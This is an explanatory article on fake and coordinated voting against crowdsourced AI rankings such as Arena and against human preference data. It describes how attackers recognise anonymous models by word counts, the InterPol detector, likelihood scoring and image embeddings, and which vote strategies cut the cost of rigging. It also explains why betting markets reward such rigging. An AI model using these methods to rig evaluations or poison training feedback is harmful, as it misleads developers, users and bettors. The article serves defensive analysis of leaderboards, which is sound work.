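# Fake and Coordinated Accounts in Crowdsourced AI Rankings and Human Feedback

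## How model rankings and human feedback are collected, and what a Sybil attack is

Crowdsourced evaluation of AI models means asking large numbers of people which model's answers they prefer, then turning their choices into a ranking or into training data. Developers rely on it because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a decent letter or a clear explanation, has no single correct answer. The largest public ranking of this kind is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena and later became a company, for a time called LMArena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users in the site's first nine months. By February 2026, Arena reported more than 5 million votes in total.

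All of this assumes that the votes come from many separate people, each judging honestly. In a Sybil attack, one party breaks this assumption by acting through many accounts that appear to belong to separate people.

### One vote, from prompt to reveal

A visitor who wants help with a cover letter, for example, can type the request into Arena's battle mode. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". This comparison is called a battle. If neither answer is clearly better, the visitor can keep chatting with both models until one is. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, lists the four buttons voters had in those years: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.

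The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, because a voter who can see a name can vote for a brand. For the same reason, Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker. Visitors do not choose which models appear and do not have to vote. A prompt without a vote still counts as an interaction, so a cheat may need many more interactions than votes to reach the target model.

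Each vote leaves a record of the prompt, the two answers, the two models and the choice, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). In the public log that Chen and colleagues used, the only information about the voter is a scrambled identifier derived from a network (IP) address. A whole office can share one address, and one person with a phone and a laptop can have two. The FAQ also invites users to cast as many votes as they like.

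### From votes to a score

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model in which each competitor has a single number for its strength. If model A has score R_A and model B has score R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model's predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance. A 10-point lead gives the higher-scored model about 51.4%, an edge no individual user would notice, and a 100-point lead gives it about 64%. At 400 points, the odds reach ten to one. The 400-point scale and the 1,000 points that Arena adds to every score just make the numbers look like chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the rescaling "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

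Arena's software finds the set of scores under which the recorded votes would have been most probable, so a win over a strong opponent raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one. Until December 2023, Arena used Elo ratings, the chess system, which update after every game and give recent games more weight. It then switched to fitting all the votes together, regardless of order, with a tie counting as half a win and half a loss. A false vote therefore keeps the same weight as an honest vote on the same pair, however old it is, until the operator finds and removes it.

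The operator can also add terms to the formula to correct for known biases. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for answer length and formatting. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that those voters favoured the answer on the left, so the formula now includes a term for position. These corrections work because many voters share the bias and someone has measured it.

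On a recent Arena leaderboard, the top model scored 1550 ± 13 from 3,309 votes and the runner-up scored 1547 ± 7 from 15,792. With a three-point gap, the leader is expected to win 50.4% of battles between the two. Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions that the error margins allow, and the leader's ran from first to third. With a 200-point gap, such as the one between claude-fable-5-high (1506) and the small model granite-4.1-8b (1306), the higher-scoring model is expected to win 76% of battles. But manipulators have the most to gain at the top, where scores are close. In simulations, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand false votes could change the order there.

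### The same judgement as training data

Developers also use records of which of two answers a person preferred to train models. A collection of these records is called preference data. Developers use it to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score used to predict which answers people will prefer. The prediction usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model again. If the reward model gives answer 1 the score r₁ and answer 2 the score r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

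A false label is harder to undo than a false vote on a leaderboard, because deleting the label doesn't change a chatbot that has already learned from it, while deleting the vote and recalculating the scores restores the ranking. Feedback collected for ranking can also be used for training, since Arena shares some of its users' feedback with model developers. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 it has also ranked models automatically with reward models built on millions of its users' preferences.

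The judgements come from volunteers, from paid raters (people hired to compare answers) and from the thumbs-up buttons under a chatbot's replies. The number of people behind a dataset varies enormously. Chiang and colleagues compared three collections:

| Dataset | Conversations | People | Conversations per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 338,704 | 143 | about 2,370 |
| OpenAssistant | 66,497 | 13,500 | about 5 |
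| Arena, January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | about 3 |

In a pool of 143 paid raters, one person who secretly holds three places supplies about 2% of the data by doing the expected amount of work for each. Forty fake accounts voting at the average rate on Arena would have supplied about 0.04%. The people running a small paid pool therefore need to know their raters well, while those running a huge open one need to watch for accounts that vote far more than average or concentrate their votes on one model.

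Thumbs-up data records a verdict on a single answer, without comparing it to another. Chen and colleagues found that such absolute verdicts drift even when everyone is honest. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. A falling approval rating for a product is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a sudden change in which model wins head-to-head comparisons would be more suspicious.

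Red-teaming bounties are payments or prizes for finding ways in which a model misbehaves, for example a prompt that gets it to give instructions it should refuse. The organiser publishes rules and a target, participants submit what they found, and judges decide which findings are real, new and serious enough to pay for. Some contests also rank the participants. RedTeam Arena, a game described by Angelopoulos and colleagues, scores players jointly with the models they attack. It matters that different accounts belong to different people whenever the rules cap what one person can earn or treat two independent reports of a flaw as confirmation.

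### Douceur's result

The term "Sybil attack" comes from work on computer networks. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher Douceur, looks at peer-to-peer systems, in which computers owned by strangers store files or check calculations for one another. These systems protect against a bad machine by giving the same task to several machines, which helps only if the machines are in fact separate. Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names under which they appear, and calls the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack.

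Suppose there is no trusted authority that vouches for who is who. Then a system has two ways to check that two identities are two entities. It can test them directly, by setting a task that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Or it can accept newcomers for whom existing members vouch. Douceur proves two limits on each:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass the direct test under ρ names.
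- Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the number of names has no limit, because the attacker passes once, frees the resources and passes again.
- If q vouchers are enough to get in, then q colluding members can vouch for as many invented ones as they like.
- Unless all members do their checking at the same time, even the weakest attacker can get several names accepted, by showing a different one to each group of vouchers.

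He concludes that without a central authority, a Sybil attack is always possible except under conditions that no large system can meet. Everyone must have nearly equal resources, checks must happen at the same time across the whole system, and each identity must be vouched for by more participants than there are bad ones.

Douceur's argument also applies to a voting site. Visitors arrive over months, so any puzzle or picture test happens one visitor at a time. An honest person with an old phone must be able to pass it, which means that an attacker with money can pass it many times. Unlike Douceur's networks, Arena has a central operator, but the operator starts out knowing nothing about who its visitors are. If it tells them apart by IP address, it implicitly relies on the authorities that assign the addresses. Douceur discusses this case and warns that an unrelated change in how addresses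 work can quietly remove the protection.

Douceur's result is about guaranteed prevention, and does not rule out making fake accounts expensive or catching most of them later. Even with a trusted authority, someone has to make sure that it gives each person only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for that. Proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct human, is an attempt to provide one.

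### Groups of real people, and AI agents

The simplest Sybil attack is one person voting from forty accounts. If forty employees of an AI company, or forty members of a fan forum, agree to vote for the same model, that is strictly collusion rather than a Sybil attack, because each account belongs to a different person. Even a perfect identity check would let all forty in, but their votes are not independent because they express a single decision. In a log of votes, the two cases may look much the same.

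AI agents acting as users mostly make ordinary Sybil attacks easier. A script that sends one prompt forty times is conspicuous, but an agent can write forty different prompts, hold a conversation about each and vote at believable hours. If one party runs all the agents, this is still a Sybil attack. An agent that votes on behalf of one real person with one account is harder to classify, because it keeps to the rule of one account per person but the site is no longer collecting human judgement.

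### Climbing the ranking without fake accounts

A model can also rise in the rankings when every voter is real, independent and honest. The best-documented case is the dispute over private testing on Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 2 million battles involving 243 models and found that some developers could test many unreleased versions at once and publish a score for only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

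Why would that help? Any score computed from a limited number of votes is partly luck, and a developer who picks the highest of several scores tends to pick a lucky one. To show it on the live site, the team entered two identical copies of one model. The clones scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine in between. In a simulation, the best of 20 variants came out about 50 points higher than a single entry would. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, and that is the number The Decoder reported.)

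Arena disputed most of this. It said that the simulation's spread between variants was arbitrary and that the clones' error margins overlapped. By Arena's own analysis, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would gain a developer about 11 points, and that gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. Arena added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it.

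Arena's figure is about what luck alone should produce. If the ± 13 points on a model with 3,309 votes is a 95% interval, the standard error is 6.6 points, and the best of 50 equally good entries would on average score about 15 points too high. Overlapping margins don't really answer the clone test, though, because a developer with many entries can pick the one that noise has pushed highest. Gains much above 15 points require variants that voters actually like to different degrees. Arena considers finding the most-liked variant a benefit of testing, whereas Singh and colleagues think it produces models fitted to Arena's voters rather than better models. Llama 4 favours the second view, because Meta acknowledged entering a version optimised for the benchmark, as The Decoder reported, and the ordinary version did much worse.

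The dispute also covered data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% lifted its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge. The objection is fair, because the experiment shows a model getting better at Arena-like questions but does not measure a rise on Arena itself. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to model developers.

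Checking voters' accounts would not have changed any of this, so the remedies are rules for entrants. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published and a limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows entrants to test multiple variants and get the results privately. But Arena labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes after release. The fresh votes correct for scores that were high by luck, but entrants can still choose the variant voters liked best.

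## Working out who would cheat, and what has been documented

Arena's rules allow testing many variants in private but not casting fake votes, so anyone who casts them takes a risk and needs a reason to do so. To predict where fake votes will come from, an operator can start by working out who would gain from a change in the rankings, and how much.

### What a high rank is worth

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) says that rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity a company gets, whether investors fund it and eventually its revenue. Rankings on small sites can also have influence. 3D Arena, where users compare AI-generated 3D objects, had only 123,243 votes when Ebert (2025) described it in *3D Arena*, but research groups had already acknowledged that its ranking influenced what they worked on.

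Arena's income gives a rough idea of how much companies care about what its voters think. In June 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, up from $30 million in January. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) noted that the January valuation was nearly triple that of May 2025. Arena's customers pay for evaluations and not for a place in the ranking, so these figures don't measure what a place is worth, but they do show that a lot of money now depends on people trusting the votes.

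### Developers, rivals, fans and saboteurs

A model's developer gains most directly from a higher rank and is also the best equipped to cheat. To vote for a model reliably, a cheat has to recognise its anonymous answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* and other studies identify models from the text alone, but a developer has easier methods. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that a developer could log everything its model writes through its commercial service and search the log for each Arena answer. The developer could also train the model to answer certain prompts in a recognisable way.

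A large developer has a lot to lose from exposure, though, and it can climb the rankings without fake votes. The version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for Arena ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled that version experimental, but many users assumed it was the same as the public release until they noticed that the release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena then tightened its rules. A start-up looking for its first investors has less of a reputation to protect and may not have the resources to train dozens of variants, so fake votes are probably more tempting to it than to Meta.

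A rival that wants to lower someone else's model in the rankings has no log of that model's answers, but it can do some damage without one. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two unrelated models can still move a third up or down relative to its neighbours. A rival could also cast clumsy fake votes in favour of a competitor's model, hoping that the operator notices and blames the competitor. There is no known case of this, but fake votes for a model don't by themselves prove who cast them.

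Enthusiasts want their favourite to win and usually gain only satisfaction from it. They are easy to mobilise because they are already separate people with separate accounts. They may not need to vote dishonestly. Fleisig and colleagues describe "strategic prompting", in which voters choose prompts that suit one model. If only one model handles Amharic well, a person who always writes in Amharic and votes for the better answer will mostly vote for that model, without knowing which one it is. A community of Amharic speakers who simply use the site in their own language would have the same effect. It's hard to see how an operator could call that cheating, so the question is more about whose prompts the ranking should represent.

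A saboteur wants to cause harm and uses the ranking to reach people. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) is about attackers who use a leaderboard to spread models with harmful behaviour built in. Such an attacker needs only enough visibility for people to download the model, not first place. A saboteur can also target later uses of the data. Fleisig and colleagues note that if someone reuses an arena's prompts to test new models, prompts chosen to favour one model will also favour similar models. Unlike the other cheaters, paid raters mostly cheat to earn more for less work.

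### Bets that pay out on Arena's ranking

People with no connection to any AI company can bet on Arena's text ranking. Several markets on Polymarket, an online prediction market, use the ranking to decide the winning outcome. Bettors buy shares in the possible outcomes of an event. A share pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of about 12%.

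Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* gives the full rule for one such market from June 2026. The market pays out on the model with "the highest arena rank based on the Chatbot Arena LLM Leaderboard" at noon Eastern Time on the named day. The rule uses the overall text table with style control off, so scores are not corrected for answer length and formatting. If models tie on rank, the one with the higher unrounded score wins, and if those scores also match, alphabetical order decides. The rule does not cover votes that Arena later finds to be fake. Before the market settled, 105 traders had exchanged about $8,000, with the favourite at 83% and the next model at 12%.

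A market of this size isn't worth much trouble. Suppose a bettor buys 4,000 shares at 12 cents, for $480, and fake votes raise the chance of winning from 12% to 50%. The expected gain is the number of shares times the rise in probability:

4,000 × (0.50 − 0.12) = $1,520

The bettor still has to pay for the votes out of this, and buying so many shares in a small market would push up the price. But other markets are much larger. In June 2026, Polymarket Explorer listed $1.81 million in trades on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of the month. That total counts every resale of the same share, so the most a cheat could win is lower. Another market will pay out based on Arena's text ranking at noon on December 31, 2026, according to Castle, a company that sells protection against bots.

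Cheating is also easier for a bettor than for a developer, because a bettor's fake votes only have to stay in the count until noon on one day, while a developer wants a rank that lasts through months of advertising. The bettor can pick a day when the top two models are nearly level. If the leaders stand at 1550 and 1547, for example, a shift of just over three points is enough to put the second model's score ahead, and between models that share a rank, a hundredth of a point can decide the bet. The bettor keeps the winnings even if Arena deletes the fake votes and the ranking recovers the next morning.

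Some bets are on a new model's first score, which is probably easier to move because it rests on few votes, so each fake vote has more weight. Arena used to announce the score of a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes. In June 2026, traders had traded $77,500 in a market on whether the next Claude Mythos model would debut at 1530 or above, and $62,900 in one on whether it would debut at 1540 or above.

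Something like this may already have happened in music. Kalshi, another prediction market, took bets in June 2026 on whether the singer Malcolm Todd would have a number-one song on Spotify in the US that month, and traders gave it a chance of about 2.5%. According to Castle, a sudden rise in streams sent one of Todd's songs to the top of the daily chart, and Kalshi paid out. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams as artificial and moved the song down to fourth. There is no public proof that a bettor bought the streams, and no evidence that Todd was involved. Despite its title, The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) calls documented cases of outright fraud "few and far between".

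Bettors have tried to influence outcomes in ways that take more effort than clicking on a website. *Hacking Polymarket* (2026), a post on the computer security blog Schneier on Security, mentions gamblers who threatened a journalist because a bet depended on his story, and others who used hair dryers on weather sensors.

### Reported attempts on public rankings

No one has publicly confirmed a case in which fake or coordinated votes changed Arena's ranking. The Llama 4 episode is confirmed, but real voters chose that model. The other evidence of manipulation on Arena consists of allegations and simulations.

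An anonymous Reddit user claimed to have manipulated Arena's votes and profited from bets on two prediction markets. People who read the post put the winnings at $10,000 to $15,000. LMArena replied that a simple script would not get past its defences, that a cheater might not notice the site discarding their votes, and that it would release a test showing that this kind of attack fails. The post was then removed at LMArena's request. Neither account shows whether the manipulation worked. A winning bet doesn't show that the votes caused the win, since the favoured model may have risen anyway. LMArena described its defences only in general terms and did not say that it had found and blocked these votes, although the post gave enough detail to look for them.

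The simulated attacks are much better documented, because researchers published their methods. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes an attack run on a copy of 1.7 million past votes, not on the live site. The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast a user could vote and a system for spotting malicious users. After the warning, it began adding logins and another test to tell people from bots.

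Fleisig and colleagues worked with about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. They allowed themselves up to 10,000 manipulated votes or, in another version, up to ten copies of an existing model. Each method raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and together they raised one by as many as 45. Ten per cent of all votes is a huge share for one attacker, although gains of two or three places required under 2%. Arena's live site has more than 5 million votes, so the same percentages would mean far more fake votes there. The results are therefore better evidence about the scoring method than about Arena's current safety.

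For rankings of image generators, the evidence is also experimental. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) found that pictures carry traces of the model that made them, so a cheat can still pick out the target when the model's name is hidden. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) showed, without any attack, that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, can change which language model comes first, and that rankings in vision, web design and search are similarly fragile. A ranking this close can change by chance, so a small amount of rigging would be hard to notice.

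Unusually, the operator of 3D Arena published the result of a check on real accounts. Users have to log in, so Ebert could compare each person's votes with the preferences of the whole community. The test flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts (0.38%) because their votes would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. (The paper gives the share of authentic users as 99.75%, which doesn't match its own count.) Chance alone should produce about 0.08 false alarms among that many people, so the 31 accounts were odd. They may have belonged to cheats, careless clickers or people with unusual taste, and the test does not show whether any of them worked together. Votes were also examined in an audit of an Arabic speech ranking.

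Ebert's test would also miss most small accounts. The median user cast eight votes. If an honest user agrees with the majority 70% of the time, the chance of disagreeing eight times in a row is 0.3⁸, or about 7 in 100,000, which is not low enough for the test to flag the account. Someone with a hundred accounts could therefore cast eight votes from each, all against the majority, without the test flagging any of them.

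### How much to infer from the lack of confirmed cases

In January 2025, Arena stated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". Arena's founders, who could inspect the logs, co-wrote the paper. Arena has also published a security policy describing its defences and replied to the Reddit post.

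The January statement is evidence against large, crude attacks, which Arena's systems should have detected, but it is weaker evidence against careful ones, because Arena could only report what it had detected. The statement is also almost two years old, and the stakes have risen a great deal since then. Outsiders can't check for themselves because the public data leaves out most of what would link one account to another. Arena also has reasons to keep quiet about any attack it finds, since disclosure could hurt its business and teach future attackers.

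The lack of public reports is stronger evidence that attempts are rare if each attempt is likely to be exposed. If each attempt had a 10% chance of exposure, ten attempts would all stay hidden about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but at a 50% chance they would all stay hidden only about 0.1% of the time. Nobody has published an estimate of the chance of exposure for Arena.

Some attacks are surely more likely to be noticed than others. If fake votes put a mediocre model in first place, users would try it and complain, as they did with Llama 4, but if fake votes swapped two excellent models three points apart, nobody would find the new order strange. The lack of scandals is therefore fairly reassuring about the broad shape of the ranking, but it is little evidence of which model was first on a given day, which is what determines bettors' payouts.

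Experience elsewhere suggests that people fake votes wherever votes matter. In July 2026, Reddit said it was revoking nearly two million fake votes a day, according to Castle. Reddit votes are easier to fake because cheats can see what they are voting for, but most are worth far less than first place on Arena.

An operator could measure its detection rate by hiring a team to attack the site with accounts it can identify afterwards, excluding their votes from the public ranking, and publishing the share its defences caught. This would be much more informative than saying it knows of no attacks. Until an operator has measured this rate, it is safer to base its defences on how much a cheat could gain, and to tighten them when a large bet is about to settle or a new model is about to get its first score.

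## Testing whether voters can tell which model wrote an answer

In each battle, Arena shows the voter two answers without naming the models that wrote them. An attacker who can't tell which answer came from the target model is about as likely to vote against it as for it, and extra accounts don't help. Hiding the names is therefore a voting site's first defence, and an operator who relies on it should measure how well it works.

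### The test, and how to read its result

The test uses a classifier, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts whether the target model wrote it. An attacker has to collect answers from many models to train one, but the operator already has them in its logs. The operator trains the classifier on some of these answers, tests it on others, and repeats this for each model in the ranking. If half of the test answers come from the target, guessing is right about 50% of the time.

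A high score on such a balanced test can mislead, because the target model is rare on a live site. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, counted over 190 models on Arena, so a given model appeared in only about 1% of battles. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, both for the target's answers and for other models' answers, and is given 10,000 answers spread evenly over 190 models. The target wrote about 53 of them, and the classifier recognises 50. It also wrongly flags about 497 answers by other models, so only 9% of the flagged answers are the target's.

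This doesn't protect the ranking much, because the 497 mistakes are spread across 189 different models. Each of those gains two or three votes by accident, while the target gains 50. In the simulations in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, lifting a model 50 places took only about 11% more votes when the classifier's accuracy was 90% instead of 100%, so an operator who measures 90% should not be reassured. A more useful measure is the share of the target's answers that the classifier catches when it wrongly flags 1% of the others, because this doesn't depend on how rare the target is.

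### Counting words

The same study shows how little an attacker needs to identify which model wrote an answer. The researchers tested 22 models on eight kinds of prompt, including ordinary English chat, Indonesian chat, maths and coding, with 200 prompts of each kind. They collected 50 answers from every model to each prompt and trained a separate classifier for each combination of prompt and target model. The best simple version looked only at how often each word appeared.

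On ordinary English prompts, this classifier was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models with detailed results. With suitable prompts, accuracy passed 95% for most models. The models were easiest to identify on prompts that involved maths, coding or languages other than English. Answer length alone gave an accuracy of 63% to 78%. Collecting the answers to 200 prompts cost at most $440.

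### Learning from near-copies of the target

*InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the attacker has not prepared for the exact prompt and some of the rival models write in a similar way. It used 12 models from six families and three targets: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts came from real Arena conversations and from Alpaca, a standard set of instructions. In each test, the detector was given two answers to a new prompt, one from the target and one from another model, and had to pick the target's. Guessing again scores 50%.

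Their method, InterPol, begins with a small open model and trains a copy of it to imitate the target's answers. It then blends the two models by averaging their weights, the internal numbers that determine what a model writes:

blended weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × imitator's weights

At α = 0 the blend writes like the original small model, and at α = 1 it writes like the imitator. The detector is another small model, which gives each answer a score. For each training prompt, it learns to score the target's answer highest, the blend's second, and the most similar answer from a real rival lowest. Training starts with α = 0.5 and then uses a closer copy, with α = 0.75. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models, so the detector is in effect a reward model that scores answers only on how much they sound like the target.

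The near-copies give the detector harder training examples without paying for more answers from the target. Averaged over the three targets, accuracy was 86.3% when the detector trained only on real rivals' answers and 95.1% with the full method. The extra computing cost about $1.14 per target.

The table gives the accuracy on Arena prompts, with a word-count classifier and an ordinary neural classifier (a language model trained to identify which model wrote an answer) for comparison. The "close" rows come from a second pool, in which the rival models all ranked near the top of Arena.

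| Target and rivals | Word counts | Neural classifier | InterPol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mixed | 70.9% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mixed | 88.7% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mixed | 85.1% | 88.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o, close | 77.3% | 76.6% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, close | 66.9% | 85.1% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, close | 76.2% | 88.2% | 98.9% |

For GPT-4o with mixed rivals, the ordinary neural classifier is only one point behind InterPol, so nearly all of the gain over word counts comes from using a language model at all. InterPol's advantage is clearer among close rivals and on Alpaca prompts, where it scored 88.7% for GPT-4o against 72.6%. Gemini is the exception, because InterPol could hardly distinguish its answers from those of GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, and was right only 58% of the time.

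Results for models from the same family are also uneven. InterPol distinguished Claude Sonnet 4 from Sonnet 3.5 in 91.5% of cases, compared with 63.5% for word counts, but distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-4o mini in only 74%. Cho and Kim describe the method as stable within families, which is hard to reconcile with the 74% result, especially since a general-purpose model given a few examples reached 87% on the same pair. However, an attacker who works for OpenAI may not mind confusing the two, since the misplaced votes would still go to an OpenAI model.

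The method also remained accurate in conditions not covered in training. Accuracy was 96% with GPT-5 as the target, and 85.4% against nine rivals that were not in the detector's training data. Without the prompt, the detector's accuracy for GPT-4o fell by just three points, so it seems to rely on writing style rather than on how well the answer fits the question.

### How much better recognition helps an attacker

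Cho and Kim then simulated attacks on a ranking rebuilt from about 140,000 public Arena battles, with no defences in place. They tried to lift three models, ranked 5th, 15th and 45th, to first or second place. Attacks using InterPol needed 19% fewer interactions on average than those using the other recognition methods, but these included guessing from the length of the answer. Compared with the neural classifier alone, the saving works out at about 6%. Better recognition hardly helped to lift OpenAI's o3 from fifth to first, which took 22,200 interactions with either InterPol or word counts.

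The voting strategy mattered far more. An attacker who also voted against any of the top three models, instead of voting only when the target appeared, needed 69.9% fewer interactions to promote o3, on average over four goals. Reaching first place took 22,200 interactions instead of 45,800, but it required 3,066 votes instead of 1,618, and an operator can look for a long run of votes against the same three models. Min and colleagues extended the idea with a classifier that identifies every model, so that any battle can help the target, and in some cases needed only hundreds of votes.

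### Why word counts did so much better in the earlier study

Classifiers that counted words identified GPT-4o mini 96% of the time in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* and GPT-4o only 71% of the time in *InterPol*. The main reason is probably control over the prompt. In the earlier study, each classifier was trained on about 40 of the target model's answers to the same question it was tested on. A model asked many times for the centre of a particular circle will use much the same words each time. The *InterPol* classifiers were trained on 1,000 different prompts and tested on new ones, so the words in an answer depended mostly on the topic.

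The choice of rival models also affects the score, but less predictably, since similarly ranked models can write differently. Switching to closely ranked rivals lowered the word-count score for Gemini from 88.7% to 66.9% but raised it for GPT-4o from 70.9% to 77.3%.

The test format should have favoured the later study, so it doesn't explain the gap. The later study's classifiers knew that one of the two answers came from the target model, while the earlier study's had to judge each answer alone. On the live site, neither answer is the target's in about 99% of battles, so InterPol's scores also overstate how well it would do there. An operator who lets people reuse prompts should expect attackers to do about as well as in the earlier study, even with crude tools.

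### Recognition without training, and with old training

Fleisig and colleagues tested a method that needs no training. For each of ten models, they took 200 answers from Arena's public data, a quarter of them written by that model. Seven of the models were open-weight, so an attacker can calculate how likely each of those models would be to write each successive word of an answer. The model that gives the answer the highest average probability is the likely source. When the researchers attributed an answer to an open-weight model, they were right more than 80% of the time, or slightly less for Qwen2-72B. For many of these models, the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough.

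The other three were OpenAI models, and OpenAI did not provide access to these probabilities. The researchers could only request one new answer to the same prompt and compare the two texts character by character. This identified the model with 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. On a site where the target model writes one answer in 190, far more of the answers flagged as the target's would come from other models.

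Classifiers also go out of date. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a detector on one old version of each of five model families. It identified the right family 99.7% of the time for those versions, 84.3% for newer ones, and 74.3% when the kind of text changed too. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. An attacker can easily retrain a classifier once a new model is released. But when Arena tests a model before release, outsiders can't collect labelled answers from it and have to rely on answers from older models in the same family. This gives a little protection to a new model's first score, when each vote has the most effect.

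### Images

Some sites that rank image generators choose the prompts themselves, but this does little to stop an attacker from recognizing the models, according to two studies that used 280 prompts from one such site, Artificial Analysis. The attacker has every candidate model generate several pictures from the displayed prompt. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its content and style. The attacker averages the lists for each model and picks the model whose average is closest to the list for the picture on the site.

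*Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* picked the right model out of 19 about 87% of the time. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) reached 91% with 22 models in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*. Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time in both cases. Variants from the same company were not much harder to tell apart, since the earlier study confused two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 only about 3% of the time. Classifiers that Naseh and colleagues trained in advance on other prompts did much worse, at 55% or less. As with text, seeing the candidates' answers to the same prompt helps a lot.

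Both studies also report about 99% accuracy on the simpler question of whether one particular model made a picture. In the later study, the target made only about one picture in 22, so a detector that always answered "no" would score about 95%. The detector for an attacker who can query only the target was right 92.6% of the time, which is worse than always answering "no". But it caught 65% of the target's pictures while wrongly flagging 6% of the others, so it would still be useful to an attacker.

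Generating five pictures from every model cost about $5.40 per prompt and allowed the models to be recognised with roughly 85% accuracy. If a site uses a fixed list of 280 prompts, an attacker could prepare for all of them for about $1,500. Changing the prompts regularly makes the attacker keep paying, but it doesn't make the models harder to recognise.

### Countermeasures

Arena discards votes when a model names itself. Without this filter, an attacker can identify many models by asking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the question "What is your model name?" revealed 13 of the tested models more than 90% of the time, though usually only the family, not the version. Any voting site should have such a filter because it is easy to add and stops the simplest attack. It can miss a name given in a disguised form, and it doesn't stop attackers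 from recognizing a model by its writing style.

Arena's style correction adjusts the scores after people have voted, so an attacker still sees the original answers. An operator could instead make the answers more alike, but the benefit seems small. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell four open-weight models apart. Its accuracy was 96.3% on normal answers, 93.0% when the models had to write one short paragraph, and 91.4% when they had to use plain text.

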